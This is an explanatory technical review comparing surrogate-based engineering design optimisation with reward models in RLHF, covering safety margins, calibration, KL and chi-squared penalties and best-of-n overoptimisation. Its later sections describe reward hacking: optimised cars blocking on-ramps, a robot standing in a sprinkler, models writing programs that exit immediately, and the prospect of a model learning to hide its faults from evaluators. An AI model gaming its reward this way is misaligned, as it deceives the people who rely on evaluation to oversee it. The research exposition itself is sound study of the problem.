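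One test of the rule used 1,152 combinations of settings for a machine learning model, all with known true scores. A search guided by a good surrogate reached the target quality in 94 true evaluations, compared with 204 for random choice. A surrogate trained only on the worse half of the settings did worse than random choice for most of the budget, but the true score of every setting it led to was checked. Without any checks, the same surrogate led to a setting with a predicted score of 0.43 and a true score of 0.34. Proving that a setting is close to the best takes far more work, and required 480,555 evaluations on average.

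An engineer can also check every step of a search. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, 2026) compares two ways of adding a neural network to a simple downhill search. The basic method measures the slope by changing each of the n variables in turn, which takes n + 1 true evaluations, and then steps downhill.

In the assisted version, the network generates extra steps between the ordinary ones. The program evaluates each extra step and keeps it only if the true objective falls by at least a set amount. After the first rejection, it goes back to the basic method. In the replacement version, the program uses the network's slope instead of the measured one, which saves n evaluations per step.

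They ran both on 117 test cases, made from 13 standard functions with up to 16 variables. They also tried the assistant with a stronger method, which fits a quadratic model inside a trust region.

| Method | Cases solved to high accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic method | 67 |
| Basic method, network assists | 84 |
| Basic method, network replaces the slope | 65 |
| Quadratic trust-region method | 88 |
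| Quadratic trust-region method, network assists | 86 |
| Py-BOBYQA, an established package of the same kind | 103 |

The replacement version also tests its steps on the true objective, so the comparison isn't simply between checked and unchecked searches. None of the steps based on the network's slope passed the test, so the program fell back on measuring the slope 678 times. When the network only assists, a bad proposal wastes one evaluation, and the main search continues from a slope it has measured. The results for the stronger methods suggest that a network helps mainly when the original search leaves room for improvement.

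These problems had no constraints. With a constraint, the test would have to include the true g as well as the objective. In the beam example, a search starting at 1.5 would then simulate the proposed beam of 0.20, find g = 0.8, and stay at 1.5. Population methods can use the same rule by simulating children before they become parents, as pre-selection does.

The check depends on comparing two simulation results reliably. Bian and Xie also tried an inventory model with random demand, in which the noise was about 1.6% of the cost. In the median run, the basic method never left its starting design, and adding the network made no difference. Changing how the search handled noisy results lowered the cost by 10.40 units, on starting designs that cost 222 to 239.

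### Keeping the search near the data

When true evaluations are scarce, the engineer can limit the search to designs that resemble those already simulated. A simple rule allows a design x only if its distance to the nearest simulated design is at most r. Any optimiser can use this rule, because it depends only on the design's dimensions. It can exclude a false feasible design even when the surrogate predicts g incorrectly, but it also excludes good designs that are unlike the simulated ones.

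Suppose the engineer has simulated beams of 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, and sets r to 0.15. The search may then use any thickness from 0.65 to 2.0, which excludes the pocket however safe the surrogate predicts it to be. A perfect optimiser now returns 0.90, which is still slightly too thin. One simulation there can correct the small bias, whereas the unrestricted search needed two simulations.

The outcome depends on where the data happen to lie. With r = 0.05, the search would return 1.05, which is safe, but only because no simulated beam was close enough to 0.90 to allow that design.

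Bian and Xie's measurements also show that a small region doesn't eliminate error. They trained networks on points from regions of different sizes and compared the predicted slopes with the true ones. In regions of radius 3.2, the error was larger than the slope. It was 5.5% of the slope in the smallest regions and only 7.5% in regions about seven times larger. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the fit, and shrinking the region further would not have removed it.

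Some engineers allow only designs inside the convex hull of the data, which contains every weighted average of the simulated designs. This can be very restrictive. Thind and colleagues tested it on the methane reactor and the Williams–Otto plant, each with five variables. Even at its loosest setting, it lost more objective value than they allowed any other method in the comparison to lose, up to 4.77 times as much.

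A limit can be less wasteful if it applies only to the predictions a design actually uses. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, designed the wing of a small glider together with its flight path. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, predicts the forces on a wing at a given angle and airspeed, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. Each round of the search has four steps:

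1. Find the best flight path for the current wing.
2. List the angles and airspeeds that occur along it.
3. Require a confidence of at least 0.6 at and around those conditions.
4. Adjust the wing to improve the flight while meeting that requirement.

Requiring confidence under all conditions would reject good wings because of conditions they never encounter. The path changes with the wing, so a fixed list of conditions could miss some that the wing encounters. The program therefore updates the list in every round.

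Affinita and colleagues tested the requirement by removing it from a task in which a glider must land in a short distance. The predicted cost fell from 192 to 160, but the confidence dropped almost to zero and the upper surface of the wing crossed the lower one. XFoil, the simulator that NeuralFoil imitates, failed to converge at 92% of the conditions near the flight path. Where it did converge, NeuralFoil's median error was 13%, compared with 3.5% for the wing designed with the requirement.

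The genetic algorithm, CMA-ES and the trust-region Bayesian optimiser in the same study all used the rule, so it isn't limited to gradient methods. But each had time to evaluate only 11 to 79 wings, so the study doesn't show whether the rule would still work in a long search by those methods.

A generator trained on known designs may stay near the data without an explicit limit. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) trained networks to produce a laser pulse for a desired fusion outcome. The networks first learned to reproduce known pulses, because otherwise their early pulses would have been too unfamiliar for the surrogate to evaluate reliably. The second stage trained them to produce pulses that both resembled known ones and gave the desired outcome on a frozen surrogate.

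The two best networks had average errors of 1.65% and 1.93% when measured with the surrogate, and 2.01% and 2.07% with the real simulator. The gap is small, but the surrogate was trained on a million simulations. The desired outcomes also came from other simulations, so the researchers knew they were achievable. Networks asked for better results than any in the data would be more likely to exploit the surrogate's errors.

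### Making the surrogate more cautious

Another option is to add a margin that grows with the surrogate's uncertainty, σ̂, and accept a design only if

ĝ(x) + kσ̂(x) ≤ 0.

Any optimiser can search on this padded constraint. The estimate σ̂ can come from a Gaussian process or an ensemble. A larger k makes the final design safer but usually heavier or more expensive.

In practice, σ̂ is at best right on average, and a search that minimises cost tends to end where the margin is too small. If σ̂ were right for every design, given the data the search used, it wouldn't matter how the optimiser chose among them. With normal errors and k = 2, a design on the padded boundary would then be infeasible 2.3% of the time.

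An ensemble has this problem when its members share an error. Suppose five networks predict g values of −0.12, −0.11, −0.10, −0.09 and −0.08 for a beam in the pocket. The average is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so with k = 2 the padded value is about −0.07. The rule accepts the beam even though its true g is 0.8, because an error shared by all five networks doesn't increase the standard deviation.

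Thind and colleagues compared a constant margin with one based on a learned estimate of the surrogate's error, adjusting both to sacrifice the same average objective value. The constant margin left fewer infeasible designs in all nine comparisons, although some of the averages cover fewer than five runs.

A constant margin can still fail where data are sparse, depending on how the engineer adds it. *Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method* (Luneau, 2024) adds a constant β to the constraint values used to train a Gaussian process. It chooses β so that the prediction is above the true constraint for a set share of random designs, such as 95%. As with the conformal margins, this doesn't guarantee the same share for designs an optimiser selects. The margin also shrinks with distance from the data. With a single noiseless data point, β raises the prediction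 by only a tenth of its value at a design whose correlation with that point is 0.1.

An engineer with a budget of simulator runs can also explore freely until the budget is used up and be cautious only when choosing the final design, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

Caution can also be part of the training. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a neural network to give low scores to the designs that a search is likely to exploit. During training, the program starts from known designs and takes 50 steps in the direction that raises the predicted score. It then adjusts the network to reduce

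½ × (mean squared error on the data) + α × (mean prediction for the designs found − mean prediction for the data).

The second term lowers the scores of the designs found and raises those of the known designs, so that the network doesn't simply become pessimistic about everything. If the network could set each prediction separately and the designs found stayed the same, the best fit would be

f̂(x) = f(x) − α[μ(x)/D(x) − 1],

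where μ(x) is how common design x is among those found and D(x) is how common it is in the data. With α = 0.5, a design three times as common among those found would score 1 too low. A known design that the search never reached would score 0.5 too high. The network is therefore cautious only where the training search went.

If α is too small, overrated designs survive, and if it is too large, the search can't move away from the data at all. Trabucco and colleagues avoid tuning α directly by limiting the gap between the two mean predictions. The final search also takes 50 gradient steps, so that it stays where training has lowered the scores. The method performed best on four of seven tasks, which included proteins, robot shapes and superconductors. The theoretical guarantee against overestimation covers only designs near the data.

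Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* that a few gradient steps reach only a small part of the unfamiliar region. A genetic algorithm or particle swarm could search well outside that part. For a learned constraint, training would have to raise ĝ at designs that wrongly look safe. Gradient steps from thicker beams would never find the beam's pocket, because no slope leads into it.

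Dao and colleagues instead train the network to avoid predictions that change sharply when its weights change slightly. This training doesn't depend on where any search goes, and it improved existing methods by up to 9.6%. They assume that some small change to the weights would turn the surrogate into the true function.

Lyu and colleagues train the surrogate to rank designs correctly instead of predicting their values, and try to make the training data more like the near-optimal designs. Their method outperformed twenty others on a range of tasks with fixed datasets. Correct ranking is enough to choose the design with the best objective value, but enforcing a constraint also requires the boundary to be in the right place. Outside the pocket, the beam surrogate ranks every thickness correctly by safety, but its boundary is still off by 0.1.

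A cautious training method doesn't guarantee a cautious surrogate. Ma and Zhao used the same method to train two models to predict deliberately low scores. When they used each model to choose the best of 100 candidates, one broke the intended guarantee in 30% of trials, while the other performed well. An engineer can tell two such models apart only by testing the designs chosen with each.

### Calibrating on the designs the optimiser returns

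Thind and colleagues' method, selected-risk calibration, sets the safety margin using designs that the optimiser has returned. It is meant for a surrogate that will serve for many related problems, such as running the same reactor under different prices. The basic version considers margins of the form

m(x) = η[(1 − θ) + θσ̂(x)/σ̄],

where σ̄ is the median uncertainty. The shape θ runs from 0, which gives a constant margin, to 1, which makes the margin proportional to the uncertainty, and η sets its size. The procedure has four steps:

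1. For each of five shapes, adjust η until the returned designs sacrifice a chosen average amount of objective value.
2. Solve 300 new problems with each shape, simulate the returned designs, and keep the shape with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin, solve another 300 problems with it, and count the violations.
4. Certify the margin if the count is low enough.

To decide what is low enough, they calculate the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce so few violations. In their experiment, the target was a failure rate of at most 12%, and a margin passed if no more than 19 of the 300 designs (6.3%) were infeasible. The threshold is well below the target because it allows for chance and for the 40 margins they tested. Theorem 3 in the paper guarantees at most a 5% chance that any certified margin misses the target. The guarantee requires no assumption about the surrogate's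 accuracy, but future problems must come from the same distribution as the test problems.

They then tried 30 of the 40 margins on 200 new problems each. The 22 certified margins had failure rates of at most 5%, and the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%.

In a separate experiment, Thind and colleagues tested a more flexible correction, fitted directly to the surrogate's errors at returned designs. They compared it with other methods that sacrificed about the same objective value. It produced no more violations than the other method in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. The table shows the share of infeasible designs for several of these methods at the largest sacrifice allowed.

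| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to errors at returned designs | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Margin based on learned uncertainty | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Same margin, with uncertainty relearned from returned designs | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble of surrogates | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Search restricted to a box around the data | 28% | 26% | 20% |

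The third row used the same 2,100 extra simulated designs as the correction, so the extra data alone don't explain the correction's advantage. The ensemble did slightly better on Hanoi, where the surrogate was already much more accurate than on the other two problems. With smaller sacrifices, the correction still left up to 42% of designs infeasible. This experiment left out the certification step, which would have rejected margins with failure rates that high.

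The method works with any optimiser, but a certificate applies only to the optimiser tested, run with the same number of starting points. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 true evaluations. That could be worthwhile for a reactor whose prices change every hour, but an engineer designing a single tailgate would do better to simulate the final design. The certificate also covers only the average over problems, so the failure rate for one type of problem could be much higher than 12%.

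### Auditing a surrogate that selects from a pool

Ma and Zhao apply the same idea to a surrogate that picks the best of N candidates. Their audit repeatedly draws a new pool, lets the surrogate choose a winner, and runs a true evaluation on that winner only. If all the winners pass, the number of trials needed to show with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most ρ is about

(1/ρ) ln(1/δ).

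If no evaluated design fails, it takes about 300 evaluations of selected designs to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of them are badly overrated, whatever the size of the pool. Checking random candidates instead would take about 30,000 evaluations for pools of 100. Selecting from a pool of N can make a rare error up to N times as common, so the engineer would have to show that at most one random candidate in 10,000 is badly overrated.

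Passing this audit means that the winners rarely turn out much worse than predicted, but not that they are close to the best candidates in their pools. Ma and Zhao prove that any audit certifying this stronger property needs a number of evaluations proportional to N/ρ in the worst case.

Their experiments show that testing a surrogate on random candidates can reveal little about how often it will lead to the selection of a badly overrated one. Two surrogates of the same type badly overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each was used to select the best of 1,000 candidates, the selected candidate was never badly overrated with the first surrogate and always was with the second.

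An audit applies to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, so the engineer must repeat it after retraining the surrogate or changing the task. In a search for neural network designs in the top 1%, an audited surrogate needed 25 times fewer true evaluations per success than random sampling. With the evaluations for training and auditing included, it needed 14 times fewer for 100 designs and six times fewer for 25. A method such as Bayesian optimisation would have been a stronger baseline than random sampling.

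The best training data for a reusable surrogate may differ from the best data for a single search. On a simulated problem with eight variables, Ma and Zhao compared ways of choosing which designs to add to the training data. They needed 1,800 evaluations to produce a surrogate that could pass the stronger audit when they always added the designs with the best predicted scores, but 600 when they added designs spread evenly over the space.

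## Reward models as surrogates, and the KL penalty

Like engineers, developers of language models need a surrogate, because tuning a model takes far more careful judgements than people have time to make. They train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then optimise the language model against its scores. The language model can end up producing answers that the reward model overrates. Kim and colleagues treat this as the same failure as a design search that exploits errors in its surrogate, and they suggest applying methods from one field to the other.

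### From comparisons to a score

The training data are comparisons. As Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure, the language model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

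P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. The scores therefore have no zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

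The developer then has the language model write several answers to each prompt, and adjusts the model's weights so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely. Researchers call the model being tuned the policy. Best-of-n sampling only selects among outputs, without changing the weights.

| Engineering design | Language model |
|---|---|
| Design | One output in best-of-n, the whole policy in tuning |
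| Surrogate | Reward model |
| True evaluation | Careful human judgement |
| Infill | New human labels on the tuned model's outputs, then retraining |
| Learned constraint | Cost or safety model |
| Trust region | KL penalty |

Experiments often use a stand-in for the human too. A much larger "gold" reward model supplies the labels and the final evaluation, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this arrangement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023).

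### A penalty on distance from the original model

Let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving output y to some prompt, and π(y) the tuned model's. The KL divergence is the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The usual objective subtracts it from the reward:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E is the average over the tuned model's outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the solution is

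π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so no other policy does better.

An output's probability therefore grows exponentially with its predicted reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, and the reward model is right about two of them:

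| Output | Original probability | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 4 | 0 |

Lowering β weakens the penalty and gives these policies:

| β | Plain | Good | Overrated | KL | Predicted average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
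| 0.75 | 67.4% | 28.5% | 4.1% | 0.26 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 6.55 | 3.92 | 0.07 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because the good output gains more than the overrated one. Below a β of about 0.43, the overrated output is the most likely of the three. The predicted average rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect when further weakening starts to do harm.

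The KL penalty offers limited protection against rare bad outputs because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. A policy that always gives an output whose original probability was one in a thousand has a KL divergence of 6.9. For one in a million, the divergence is 13.8, so making a bad output a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9β to the penalty for always giving it.

A larger β does make the overrated output less likely, though. The KL penalty resembles a trust region more than a constraint penalty, except that it has no hard boundary and stays centred on the original model.

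### A penalty on predicted harm

The developer knows the probabilities that the tuned and reference models assign to any output, so the log-ratio in the KL penalty needs no learned estimate. But the log-ratio doesn't directly measure harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) began with a small model, Alpaca-7B, that gave harmful answers to 53% of the paper's test prompts, and a tuned model with zero KL divergence from it would do the same.

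They therefore trained a second network, the cost model, to predict harm. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They also ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the safety labels pushes the cost C above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones, which gives C a meaningful zero point that a reward model's score lacks.

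*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the resulting problem with both safeguards:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀) subject to E[C(y)] ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest average cost allowed. Safe RLHF enforces the limit by subtracting λC from the reward and raising λ while the average predicted cost is too high.

Safe RLHF's constraint is learned, so no value of λ penalises a harmful output that the cost model rates as harmless. The method can reward such an output, just as the augmented Lagrangian rewards false slack. For example, if the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of −2, subtracting λC adds 2λ to the answer's score.

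The limit also applies to the average cost across answers, whereas an engineer's constraint applies to the one design that gets built. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to satisfy the constraint but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee even for the average. A guarantee on learned cost would still depend on the cost model measuring harm correctly.

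After three rounds, human annotators judged 2.45% of the tuned model's answers harmful, down from 53.08%. In each round, researchers gathered answers from the current model, had people label them, and retrained the reward and cost models, which amounts to infill. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The cost model distinguished safe from unsafe answers with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two, perhaps because the prompts had become harder. The fresh labels, new prompts and additional training may all have contributed to the fall in harmful answers, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

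Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 in place of the adjustable λ. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the answers.

A badly combined objective can fail even when every component is measured correctly. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded models for correct answers and for short ones. One model trained on the sum of the two rewards was asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, and replied only "1" (the answer is 4). Brevity is easier to achieve than correctness, so training drifted towards it. Methods that used constraints also lost accuracy. Li and colleagues' remedy gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, much as Deb's ranking puts feasibility before objective value. One model solved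 58% of problems within four attempts with this rule and 22% with the simple sum.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the constraint on the reward scores themselves, so that tuning doesn't push any reward model past the point where it stops being useful. They found that, with several reward models, this point depends on how the models' scores are correlated. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version for a single reward model. The developer first tunes without a KL penalty and compares the scores with a gold model's to find this point. A second run then stays as close as possible to the original model while reaching the reward score at that point. The method needs true evaluations to find the point, but it doesn't require guessing β.

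### Large errors at a small distance

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), whether a small KL divergence protects the true reward depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors on the original model's outputs. The error is the predicted reward minus the true reward, and its distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average predicted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but almost no gain in true reward.

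Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This adds about 15 to the average predicted reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the original model. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003. The policy behaves like the original model almost all the time and occasionally gives an output with an extremely high score.

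By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, the average true reward rises without limit as β falls, provided that true reward has no upper limit.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. A bounded reward model prevents the problem, but capping the reward can create errors if real outcomes vary enormously, as in stock trading.

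They also tested two open reward models, mainly on tens of thousands of sampled texts, and most of the evidence suggested that the reward distributions had light tails. They searched for strings with unusually high scores but found none that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

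Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in practice depend on quality. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, but for middling outputs it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs, so selecting hard enough on the score does not improve true quality. The three-output example also breaks the independence assumption, because its worst output has the largest error.

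### A steeper penalty

The chi-squared divergence charges much more for rare outputs:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

If a policy always gives an output that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, its chi-squared divergence is 999 and its KL divergence is 6.9. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, favour this measure because it connects the reward model's accuracy on familiar outputs to its accuracy on the tuned model's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

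average error on π's outputs ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on π₀'s outputs.

If the typical error on the original model's outputs is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 3, the average error after tuning is at most 0.2, a limit that an ordinary accuracy test does not provide.

With a chi-squared penalty, an output's probability grows in proportion to its reward above some cut-off instead of exponentially. In the three-output example, a β of 0.05 gives the good output 97% and the overrated one 3%, for a true average of 1.94. With the KL penalty, no β gets the true average above 1.25. The chi-squared penalty can still fail if β is too low. At 0.001, the overrated output gets all the probability. The example is also an easy case, because the good output starts out a hundred times more common than the overrated one. The penalty would limit a good output just as much if it were as rare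 as the overrated one.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derived the same penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the original policy. In one of their simulations, average speed was the proxy for smooth traffic. The optimised self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

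Their language model experiment used a larger reward model as the ground truth. The table shows the median of five runs at the best setting of each penalty.

| Tuning | True reward |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Original model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |

Using some penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The top two penalties differed by less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths.

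For systems that take many actions in sequence, what the penalty applies to matters more. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising differences between individual actions did not improve on the original policy with either divergence. Penalising differences in the situations the policy reached, together with its actions there, cut the losses by about a third. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two approaches are equivalent.

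Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and optimise for the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. If the correlation is ρ and tuning raises the proxy by p standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

ρp − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − p²)

of its own standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8, p = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.2. If χ² is 5, the bound is −0.4, and the policy may have become worse. Across five environments, the method had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. That is the quantity it optimises, so the win is unsurprising, but it also had higher and steadier average rewards over a large range of correlations. The bound doesn't cover behaviour that the original policy never shows, where the correlation places no limit on how bad the true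 reward can be.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

Another cautious approach is to lower the score of any output the reward model may be wrong about. The early method was to train several reward models and use either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested both kinds of rule. Ono and colleagues report that these rules reduced reward hacking, but that later work found optimisers still exploited ensembles through features that every member wrongly rewards. The five networks that agreed about the beam in the pocket had the same problem.

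Ono and colleagues use a single reward model and estimate the smallest change to its last layer that would move an output's reward from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse. They divide the gap between the output's reward and the average by the distance between its internal features and the group's average features. If two outputs both lead by 0.2, and their feature distances are 4 and 0.5, the results are 0.05 and 0.4. A much smaller change would erase the first output's lead, so that output has less influence on the tuning. In most of their tests, this method had the highest win rate according to a gold model.

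In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) modify the reward used in best-of-n. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. This error tends to be larger on unusual answers. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning add the same kind of error as a bonus, but in best-of-n nobody checks the answer before it is used.

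They generated up to 512 answers per question with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two benchmarks cover harder mathematics and general reasoning. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
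| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus error | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest error only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it elsewhere. But on the two benchmarks that the small network hadn't trained on, ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was unreliable there, so part of the gain came from relying on it less. Predicting the reward model's features also mattered. When the small network learned to predict a random network's features instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

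### Where the comparison breaks down

A true evaluation is harder to define for language than for a beam. A deterministic simulator returns the same result each time it is run on the same design. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness, 67% on safety, and only 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. New labels therefore correct a reward model less reliably than a simulator run corrects a surrogate, and people may disagree about what the correct answer is. Labels are also expensive, so many developers tune on a fixed set of comparisons. A larger reward model used in place of the truth has errors too. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't tune directly on theirs because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it.

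The space of outputs has no real equivalent of the beam's thickness axis. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible texts in their experiment at more than 10^2000, and changing one word can reverse a text's meaning. That space has no smooth boundary where a constraint could be active. The policy's weights, however, vary smoothly, and a limit on the average penalty can be active for the policy as a whole. We can infer little from that about any single answer.

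However, the search starts from a much better place than a random population, because the language model already writes mostly sensible text. The original model's probability of producing the highest-scoring string in Kwa and colleagues' search was about 10^−582, so best-of-n would never find it. Starting from the language model protects against overrated gibberish but not against answers that are fluent, plausible and wrong. Tuning also produces a single policy for all prompts, so a habit that earns undeserved reward on some prompts can spread to others, whereas a search for one tailgate design doesn't affect the next search.

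The largest difference is in what is being optimised. Unlike a beam, which contains no information about the simulator that tests it, a language model has learned from text written by people, including text about how people judge things, and tuning could strengthen whatever helps it predict the evaluator. Trial and error is enough to explain existing examples. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, a robot that should water tomatoes earns reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. Some of Li and colleagues' models wrote programs that exited immediately, which earned the reward for speed. But a system that could predict its evaluators might produce answers whose faults people tend to miss. New labels from the same people would then repeat the reward model's mistake instead of correcting it.

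## Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and evolution strategies against a proxy reward

Developers can optimise a language model against a proxy reward with best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning or evolution strategies. Comparisons find that these methods differ in how they exploit the reward, but which one exploits it most depends on the reward, the task and how far the search goes.

### The first measured curves

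The standard reference is a set of experiments by Gao and colleagues, first released in October 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the preferred answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

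The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, using the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, d, as the measure of distance:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models, and this β is not the penalty strength from the previous section. A larger α makes the score rise faster at the start, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

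For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, so in this example best-of-n would become impractical long before it did worse than the original model.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite, but it has been useful elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that tune a language model on human comparisons without training a separate reward model.

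The optimiser's curse with independent normal errors can't explain why the true score fell, because with such errors it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models' errors must have had a different distribution or that some other mechanism also contributed.

### Why KL is a poor common yardstick

At a given KL divergence, best-of-n gained more than reinforcement learning and started to overoptimise sooner. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods, so this does not establish that best-of-n is the more aggressive optimiser.

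The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It is exact if no answer can appear twice and an upper bound otherwise. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) credits the bound to Ahmad Beirami and colleagues. If the highest-scoring answer has an original probability of one in 200, for example, the true divergence levels off at log 200, or 5.3, as n grows.

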